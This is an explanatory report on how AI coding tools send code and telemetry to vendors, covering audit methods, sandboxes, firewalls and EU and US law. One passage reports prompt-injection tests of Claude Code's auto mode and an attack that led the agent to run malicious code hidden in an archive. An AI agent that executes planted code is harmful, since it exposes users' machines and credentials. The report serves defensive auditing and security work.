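| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS logs | The hostnames the machine looks up | Contents, volume, connections to fixed addresses, encrypted lookups |
| Packet capture | The address, timing and size of every connection | Contents of encrypted traffic, the process responsible |
| Intercepting proxy | Full requests and replies | Traffic that bypasses it, connections that reject its certificate, data the client has already encrypted |
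| System-call tracing | The files each process opens, the programs it starts, the connections it makes | What the program does with data in memory, contents of encrypted traffic |
| Binary inspection | Built-in addresses, setting names and upload code, even if the code has not run | Whether the code runs, the current server-side flags |

System-call tracing records a program's requests to the operating system. If the trace shows the client opening every file after the trivial prompt, the developer has good reason to look for an upload, although the client may only be building a local index.

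On Windows, the logging tool Sysmon can link network connections to processes. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Sysmon records new processes and network connections, and can record which process looked up a hostname. The paper also describes research on encrypted traffic, including a system that identified the agent behind recorded traffic with a score of 0.866 out of 1. Such analysis gives only a probable answer and can't identify the process or user responsible.

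Binary inspection can be as simple as listing the readable text in a program. In July 2026, Willison (2026) ran the `strings` command on Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is good evidence that the client included a new version of a component called Bun. Using the same method, cereblab found the name of xAI's storage area.

### How much a clean result proves

If a tool uploads data in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

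P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool does something in 5% of sessions, a developer who tests 20 sessions has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 59 sessions, or 299 if the behaviour occurs in only 1% of sessions.

This calculation doesn't work for server-side flags, because sessions on the same account are not independent. If a vendor turns on an upload in every session for 5% of accounts, a developer testing with one account has a 95% chance of missing it, however many sessions they run.

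A mixed case shows how best to spend the runs. Let a be the share of accounts with the flag and s the share of their sessions in which the upload occurs. With m accounts chosen at random and n runs on each, the chance of missing the upload is

P(miss) = [1 − a + a(1 − s)ⁿ]ᵐ

If a is 10% and s is 50%, the upload still occurs in 5% of all sessions. With sixty runs on one account, the chance of missing it is 90%. The chance falls to 29% with five runs on each of 12 accounts, and to less than 5% with one run on each of 60 accounts. Developers who pool results from different accounts are therefore more likely to detect the upload than a single developer who repeats the test. Pooling helps less if the participants all have the same employer, country or subscription, because a flag may depend on any of these.

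Repeated tests can also miss a condition that nobody thought to try. Yuan and colleagues tested malicious tools that attacked every time the agent used them, and left delayed or conditional attacks to future work. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which another model decides whether to allow the agent's actions, had a similar gap. Willison reports that outside testers made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that used hidden instructions to try to misdirect the agent, and none succeeded. In August, Johann Rehberger described an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. It hid malicious code in a downloaded archive, and the agent ran that code without reading an instruction to do so.

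Certificate pinning can keep a proxy from reading any of a program's traffic, because the program accepts only certain certificates, even if the operating system trusts the proxy's. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, obtained readable traffic from only 8 of the 20 apps it could run, despite using a tool that removes pinning. Pinning normally shows up as a failed connection, so an auditor should record failures as well as completed requests.

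When a tool encrypts data before sending it, as ZCode does, the encryption is harder to notice because the connection succeeds. The developer can estimate what an unreadable block contains from its size, read the client's code, or record the data inside the client before the client encrypts it.

A clean result can also go out of date. xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads without changing the program, and a vendor could start uploads the same way. Hyrax (2026) points to a script by wetlink that repeats a canary test after each update. Since vendors can change flags between updates, it makes sense to run such a test on a schedule too.

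A traffic capture on the developer's machine can't show what happens on the vendor's server. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* notes that Cursor may keep prompts that trigger its abuse checks, even in Privacy Mode. The outgoing request would look the same to a developer whether Cursor kept the prompt or deleted it.

### Limiting what can leave

Unlike an audit, a default-deny firewall can stop an upload that no test has found, because it blocks every destination except those on a list. OpenAI runs Codex internally under a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The list needs maintenance, since installations and tests fail until someone adds the hosts they need. A firewall also can't stop uploads to a host the tool requires, as with Grok Build, or to another customer's account on an approved host.

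Enforcing the list outside the coding tool is safer. Codex can filter domains itself, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that its checks don't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a hostname. OpenAI advises developers who face that threat to also restrict traffic at a lower level of the network.

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use. Codex sandboxes the commands its agent runs and gives them no network access by default. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it, though a setting makes the client exit instead. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can still read most files on the computer, including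 credential files.

A sandbox that covers only commands does not limit the client's own uploads. To limit those too, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. If the developer shares only one project with the container, the client can't copy the rest of the disk, though it can still send that project to any host it can reach. A container takes time to set up, and some tools will not work inside it. Even in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, plain SSH and most database drivers can't connect because they ignore its proxy.

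Approval prompts are a weaker defence. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

Giving the agent separate credentials limits the damage if a secret leaks. A password for a test database, for example, should not open the production one. The developer then has more accounts to manage, though, and some faults appear only with production data. Claude Code can also hide a credential from sandboxed commands by giving them a placeholder, which a local proxy replaces with the real value on requests to approved hosts. This needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Codex can withhold environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, but this filter would miss a password in `DATABASE_URL`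 unless the developer added a rule for it.

Managed settings let a company enforce these limits on its developers' machines. Administrators can restrict Claude Code to approved domains and can stop Codex from reading files such as `.env`. The company has to administer these settings, and developers whose work needs an exception have to wait for it.

Codex can download a company's rules from OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says the client continues without them if the download fails and the machine has no valid saved copy. Storing the rules in a file on the machine avoids that failure. Managed settings also work only if the client enforces them, so they are a poor defence against a vendor the company distrusts.

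A local model removes the need to send code to a vendor's model. Codex can use one through Ollama or LM Studio, programs that run models on the developer's computer, but the developer has to turn off Codex's usage metrics separately. Running a capable model requires expensive hardware, and the results may be worse. Zechner found in 2025 that other models worked poorly in Claude Code, partly because Anthropic had tuned the tool for its own models.

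### Current controls in five tools

The entries below for Claude Code and Codex come mainly from vendor documentation dated May to December 2026. Arize compared all five vendors' training terms on 15 July. The remaining entries come from vendor pages and tests described earlier.

| Tool | Telemetry | Training on individual accounts | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING`, or one switch for all nonessential traffic | User chooses during setup | Command sandbox, off by default; separate switch for hostname checks |
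| Codex | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` | Allowed unless the user opts out | Command sandbox, on by default with no network access |
| Cursor | Pye found no switch in 2025 | Allowed unless Privacy Mode is on | Ignore lists keep files out of the index |
| GitHub Copilot | A switch that left some requests running in Pye's 2025 test | Allowed unless the user opts out, since 24 April 2026 | Firewall for the coding agent; separate telemetry hosts that a company can block |
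| Grok Build | `telemetry = false` under `[features]` | "Improve the model" setting, default not disclosed | `trace_upload = false` for session archives; `disable_codebase_upload` for repositories, if the installed version still supports it |

Training controls do not stop the client from sending code. Business customers often have different terms. GitHub exempts Business and Enterprise customers from training, and Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code unless they choose to provide it for that purpose.

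Zero data retention is mostly unavailable to individuals. Anthropic enables it organisation by organisation, and OpenAI requires approval. On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps data for five years if users agree to its use in training and 30 days if they refuse.

Pye decrypted Copilot's traffic but could read Cursor's messages only in part, so Arize's claim that outsiders can't verify what these tools send is too pessimistic about Copilot and partly right about Cursor. Arize also recommends its own plugin for recording what agents do, but the plugin sends every session to Arize's monitoring service, which gives a developer who installs it another destination to audit.

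Codex has a protection that Claude Code lacked when repositories redirected its requests. According to OpenAI, Codex ignores project settings that would change the model's address, redirect credentials or export logs, and shows a warning when it finds one. Developers who need a custom address have to set it in their own configuration file.

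## Where legitimate telemetry ends

An audit can show which data left a machine, but not whether the vendor was entitled to it. Vendors, privacy advocates and company security teams judge that differently.

### Three positions

Vendors worry about faults that nobody reports. Suppose a bug crashes a coding tool on one machine in 10,000 each week. If 1,000 users send crash reports, the vendor has about a 10% chance of hearing about it in a given week. If a million users send them, the vendor receives about 100 reports a week, enough to start seeing a pattern. Asking permission shrinks the sample and, as the Go team found, can skew it.

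The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will also require software makers to test their products' security regularly and repair vulnerabilities without delay. BSA, a trade association for software companies, has asked European governments not to require consent for low-risk processing, such as detecting fraud and security problems. BSA was writing about cookies and similar technologies, but a coding tool's vendor could make the same argument. It is a good argument for collecting a little technical data from many machines, but not for copying repositories, since a stack trace is usually enough to start investigating a crash.

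Privacy advocates want protection to apply before data leaves the user's machine. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, defends European rules that apply "at the moment of access", whether or not the information is personal. Later remedies are weak, because deleting a stolen password from a server does not help if somebody has already copied it. Advocates also want users to be able to refuse telemetry without losing unrelated features. Claude Code does not meet this standard, because turning telemetry off also disables the features that depend on server-side flags.

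However, users can approve a prompt without thinking about it. In the Anthropic study described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If a tool asks about every crash report, its users may get used to approving requests and approve one they should refuse.

Security teams ask who had the right to release the data. If a production password reaches a vendor without permission, the team has to replace it, whether the vendor wanted training data or packaged the files carelessly. 财经网's *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (2026) describes a technology company with just over ten employees whose founder banned ZCode after the disclosure. AI writes 80% of the company's code, and the founder had switched its main model to Z.ai's only the month before. A user elsewhere reported that their employer had blocked ZCode and, temporarily, the cloud provider that received its uploads.

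A team can reasonably ignore the vendor's intent when deciding which passwords to replace, but intent matters more when deciding whether to keep using the vendor, because an honest mistake is easier to correct than a deliberate policy. Blocking an entire cloud provider can cut off services unrelated to the upload.

### Five questions

The three groups are partly answering different questions:

1. Does the task the developer asked for need the data?
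2. Did the vendor disclose this particular collection beforehand? A policy that mentions "usage data" does not disclose a copy of the repository.
3. Does the switch stop the client from sending the data, or only limit what the vendor does with it later?
4. Can the user inspect what the client sends?
5. Did the person who agreed have authority over the code?

The table applies them to four cases from 2026 and two ordinary kinds of traffic. The crash report is one the vendor documents, and it contains no code.

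| Case | Does the task need it? | Specific disclosure? | Does a switch stop it? | Can the user inspect it? | Authority over the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | No, but repairs to the product may | Yes | Usually | Usually, with a proxy | Not needed |
| Opened file in a model request | Yes | Yes | Only by not using the remote model | Usually, with a proxy | Only if the code's owner approved the tool |
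| Claude Code mark | No | No | No switch known | Yes, by comparing bytes | Not needed, since the mark held no code |
| Grok Build upload | No | cereblab found none | A local setting did, but the training switch did not | Yes, with a proxy | Often lacking for an employer's code |
| ZCode snapshot | No | No | Neither switch did | No, only Z.ai had the key | Often lacking for an employer's code |
| Malicious extension | No | No | None reported | Yes, after decoding | No |

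A transfer can be legitimate even if the answer to one of these questions is "no." A crash report doesn't help with the developer's current task, but it can be acceptable if the vendor has described it and the user can turn it off. An opened file has no separate switch because the remote model cannot work without it. Disclosure and a working switch matter much more when the task does not need the data, because the user has given no other sign of agreeing.

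Good answers to the other questions cannot make up for a lack of authority to share the data. A vendor could describe a repository upload plainly, and a contractor could knowingly accept it, but the code might still belong to a client who had forbidden the upload.

The malicious extensions and the Grok Build upload have similar answers in the table because the questions assess the transfer, not the motive. Few people would put xAI in the same category as the extensions' publishers, and motive does affect the remedy, since xAI stopped the uploads when challenged, while malware has to be removed. In both cases, developers whose passwords left the machine have to replace them.

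### Volume and concealment

The largest captured Grok Build upload was 5.10 GiB, while the Claude Code mark carried at most three bits. But anyone reading a marked Claude Code request would probably have seen only an ordinary date, whereas cereblab could clone a git bundle captured from Grok Build and read its files.

| | Readable in decrypted traffic | Concealed even in decrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
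| Small | Crash report | Claude Code mark |
| Large | Grok Build upload | ZCode snapshot |

A large upload probably exceeds what the task needs and may include code that the developer has no right to share. Concealing a transfer prevents people from deciding whether to accept it. If Anthropic had announced the mark, most of the objection to it would have disappeared, because the mark held no code. Announcing the Grok Build upload would have let developers refuse it, but a one-line fix still would not have needed years of Git history.

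Neither property measures harm directly. A 40-character access key is 320 bits, smaller than almost any crash report, but it can give someone access to a company's cloud account. The largest captured upload harmed nobody because it came from a 12 GB repository of random data that cereblab used to test Grok Build.

### Who can agree to what

Developers often accept terms that cover code somebody else owns. 虎嗅网 argues that informed consent cannot solve this problem, because the individual clicks "agree" while the employer and its customers suffer from a leak. That is true when an individual consents, but a company can give valid permission itself through a contract with the vendor and settings that its staff cannot change.

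A contractor who repairs a bank's payment system on their own laptop can agree to send crash reports that contain none of the bank's data, but only the bank can agree to release its source code. If the bank has approved a coding agent for that repository, the agent's model requests are authorised. That approval would not normally cover passwords somebody deleted from the repository's history three years ago. It also may not cover using the agent through the contractor's personal account, since consumer accounts often have different terms on training and retention.

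An employer's permission has limits too. In Pye's test, Copilot's telemetry included the intervals between keystrokes, which describe the programmer rather than the code. European privacy law gives employees rights over such data that their employer cannot simply waive. A tool may therefore need the company's permission to collect code and a separate legal basis to collect data about employees.

Vendors should obtain authorisation for particular files and functions, according to He Yuan, who runs a data law research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and whose comments 财经网 reported. Companies, in turn, should manage coding tools as they manage other suppliers and specify which code each tool may receive. If ZCode's client had asked for permission, a developer could have decided without reading a privacy policy whether to send 42,411 files, including the project's Git history, to Alibaba's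 cloud storage.

### Europe's rule on access to devices

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the source of Europe's cookie banners, covers much more than cookies. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. The directive, as quoted by the law firm Hunton, also requires that users first receive "clear and comprehensive information". It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested.

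The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets the article broadly. Three points in the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) bear on coding tools:

- The article protects any information on the device, personal or not. Source code therefore counts.
- It protects the legitimate interests of companies as well as individuals' privacy.
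- It applies when a company distributes software that then contacts an API over the network. Most coding clients do exactly that.

The guidelines also cite an earlier opinion that reading a network card's hardware address through the operating system requires consent. By the same reasoning, Claude Code gained access to information when it read the computer's time zone and reported the result in a punctuation mark. This text is from the version the EDPB published for consultation. The revised version of October 2024 made minimal changes, according to Mondaq (2023, updated later).

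The guidelines do not address the exceptions, so applying them takes judgement. A file that the agent opens for a requested repair should qualify as strictly necessary. The Claude Code mark, the Grok Build upload and the ZCode snapshot would be hard to fit into either exception. A crash report is not strictly necessary for the developer's task either, so on a strict reading it needs consent, but many tools send such reports by default. No regulator appears to have settled this conflict for coding assistants.

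The rule may change. In October 2026, EU governments adopted a negotiating position on privacy and data law, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo's examples include counting a website's audience, but not crash reports from a coding tool. The European Parliament is still considering more than 1,000 amendments and has no agreed position, so negotiations cannot start and the current article still applies.

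### Data minimisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Code such as a sorting algorithm does not normally qualify, but a repository often contains personal data too. Git records an author's name and email address with every commit, and test files may hold real customers' details. A vendor that uploads a repository's history will therefore usually receive personal data, even if it wanted only the code.

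The GDPR also requires a vendor that processes personal data on a company's behalf to follow the company's instructions. If the vendor breaks the rules by choosing its own purpose for the data, it becomes responsible for that use as though it had collected the data for itself.

The proposed changes could narrow this protection. Rijo reports that the governments' text would make the definition of personal data relative, which broadly means the same data could be personal for one company and not for another. Claude Code's telemetry includes account identifiers, so Anthropic could still link it to people. An analytics company that received only hashed identifiers might have a better argument that it held no personal data.

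The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to addressing the disputes of 2026. It covers most software sold in the EU, and under Annex I a product may handle only the data, "personal or other", that it needs for its intended purpose. The words "or other" extend the protection to source code.

The act also covers free programs if their maker uses them to earn money from other services, so a free client for a paid model would normally be covered. Publishing the source code would not exempt a vendor that still makes money from the client. Encryption alone would not satisfy the act, which lists confidentiality and data minimisation separately. ZCode's encryption could help protect a snapshot from strangers, but it would not justify the snapshot's size.

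One of the act's two weaknesses is how much it leaves to manufacturers. The manufacturer defines the product's intended purpose, so a vendor might claim that debugging or documentation requires the whole repository. But it would have to state that purpose in the product's accompanying information, so buyers could object. The manufacturer also carries out the risk assessment that determines how the requirements apply.

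The act's other weakness is timing, since most of it applies only from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then have to meet the main requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Coding agents change so often that many may lose this exemption, but a weekly update is not automatically a substantial modification. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms the dates and reports that the European Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026.

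### Deception and trade secrets

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that would affect their decisions. ZCode's "Repository snapshot index" switch could well meet this test, because turning it off did not stop the snapshots. So could the reported marketing claim that Grok Build did not transmit code.

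Disclosing data collection only in the small print may not be a defence. In 2009 the FTC brought a case against a Sears company that had offered customers software to track their "online browsing". The software also recorded details from secure pages, including bank statements and prescription records, and the company explained this only in a long licence agreement. The FTC called that deceptive, and the company settled. A coding tool that uploaded a repository could face the same objection if its disclosure was a mention of "service data" deep in its terms.

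A vendor that honestly discloses everything faces much less legal risk under the rule on deception, however much data it collects. The separate rule on unfairness covers substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. It might apply to an undisclosed upload of working passwords.

Trade-secret law protects code directly. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, set similar conditions. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A company's source code will often qualify unless the company has published it.

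Under the EU directive, copying files that contain a trade secret is unlawful with neither authorisation nor the consent of the holder, meaning whoever lawfully controls the secret, usually the employer or client. This supports the security teams' emphasis on authority. But a vendor could reply that its terms allowed the upload and that the developer accepted them on the company's behalf. It could also argue that a company with no rules about coding tools had not taken reasonable steps to keep its code secret. Approving particular tools for particular repositories would therefore help a company argue its case in court as well as prevent leaks.

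| Rule | Does it protect personal data? | Does it protect source code? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | Yes | Yes, when it is on a user's device | No consent needed for access that a requested service strictly requires |
| GDPR data minimisation | Yes | Only the personal data in it | Most code is not about a person |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Yes | Yes | Applies from December 2027, and the maker defines the purpose |
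| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes | Yes, if the practice is deceptive or unfair | No general limit on honestly disclosed collection |
| Trade-secret law | Only if it is part of a secret | Yes, if the owner kept it secret | The owner must have taken reasonable steps |

### Official responses

A Chinese warning about Claude Code appears to be the only public action by a regulator over these cases. On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with China's industry ministry, said the tool contained "security backdoor risks". It told organisations to check their systems, uninstall or upgrade the tool, and monitor their network traffic more closely, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Neither that report nor China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026) mentions a fine or an order against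 Anthropic.

According to both reports, the database said that Claude Code could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers without their consent. If it was referring to the hidden mark, that description was too broad, because the mark's three bits revealed neither a user's location nor their identity. Claude Code's ordinary telemetry did include account identifiers, but users could turn it off. The advice to upgrade was sound, since Anthropic had removed the mark a week earlier.

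As of early December 2026, no regulatory case or lawsuit over the Grok Build or ZCode uploads appears to be public. Taiyuan Chengming Technology's formal letter to Z.ai is the closest known step towards a legal claim.

A claimant would have difficulty in practice because the vendor has the best records of which files arrived and who opened them. After the disclosures, xAI and Z.ai each promised to delete the uploaded data or said they had done so. Deletion protects customers from later misuse but can also destroy evidence of what the company received. A better response would be to delete the code but keep a record of each upload's account, time, size and file list, and of any staff access.

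### Do security rules overlook vendors?

虎嗅网 also claims that the industry's security framework for AI agents has no rule that restrains vendors. Its article contrasts outside threats, such as prompt injection, with uploads by a component the vendor built in.

EU law can restrict a vendor's own data collection even when no attacker is involved. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies to a company that instructs its own software to send information from a user's device, and the GDPR applies to the company that decides why to collect personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act's data minimisation rule applies to the design of the product itself.

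The claim is more accurate about security practice. The act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, a week before ferstar's article about ZCode. They cover both severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that malicious actors are exploiting. A repository upload might count as an incident if it compromised confidential data, but a vendor that considers the upload a normal feature is unlikely to report it. Common defences can also miss such an upload, because a signed update proves only that the vendor made the program, and an allowlist usually has to include the vendor's servers.

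虎嗅网 adds that individuals, not regulators or auditors, discovered the problems, often by chance. Chance helped with ZCode, which ferstar investigated after running short of disk space. But cereblab tested Grok Build deliberately, and other researchers could repeat the test. Vendors had legal duties in 2026, but nobody seems to have been routinely checking whether coding tools complied.

### What vendors could publish

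虎嗅网 proposes that vendors publish a statement of outgoing traffic, keep logs that users can read, and take out liability insurance. Z.ai and xAI have published source code, and Z.ai has commissioned outside checks. Each measure gives outsiders some evidence, but none covers the whole path from the developer's disk to the vendor's storage.

A list of hosts is easy to publish and useful for setting up a firewall, but a correct list can still hide an upload, as xAI's did. Each entry would be more useful if it also listed the kinds of data sent, the event that triggers the transfer, the usual size and the setting that stops it. For Grok Build, such an entry would have had to mention a git bundle. Outsiders could then test the entry with canaries and a proxy, although they could not prove that it was complete for every account and server-side flag.

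Readable local logs would help show what encrypted uploads contain. Before encrypting a request, the client could save a copy of its contents, or at least a list of the files. ZCode kept such a list, and ferstar relied on it. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, where the risk assessment calls for it.

The client writes its own log, so it could omit data, either by design or because of a bug. A developer can find large omissions by comparing the sizes in the log with a packet capture, but three extra bits would not show up. The log can also become a store of secrets on the machine, so it needs a retention limit and restricted access.

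An open client lets people read the upload code and check the conditions that trigger it. This works best with reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the published source and get exactly the program the vendor distributes. According to 财经网, developers found that Z.ai still offered a closed version of ZCode, with discounts and free usage that users of the open version could not get. ZCode had roughly two million users by mid-September, and many of them therefore had a reason to keep the version whose code outsiders could not read.

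Published source code often lacks its history too. The ZCode repository had only two commits, as ferstar pointed out in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026). xAI's repository had only one. Full histories could have shown when programmers added the snapshots and what they said the snapshots were for.

Independent auditors can examine the vendor's servers, if the vendor lets them. The published summaries of the two ZCode reviews did not resolve whether anyone had opened or copied the files before Z.ai deleted them. To find out, an auditor would need the storage access logs and records of when Z.ai used its private key. An audit can also go out of date, as a developer's own test can. Publishing the full report would at least show customers which systems and dates the auditors covered.

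Insurance would pay for some of the damage and give the insurer a reason to inspect the vendor's practices. It would not help a developer find out whether a particular file had left the machine, and a payout could not make a disclosed secret private again.

虎嗅网 doubts that vendors will adopt these measures unless corporate buyers demand them or another accident exposes a problem. Buyers have some power because the Cyber Resilience Act lets any organisation set stricter requirements for the products it buys. A company could require a traffic statement, readable logs, advance notice of new kinds of upload and the right to inspect access records. Individual developers cannot negotiate such terms, but they would benefit if the vendor built the same client for everyone.
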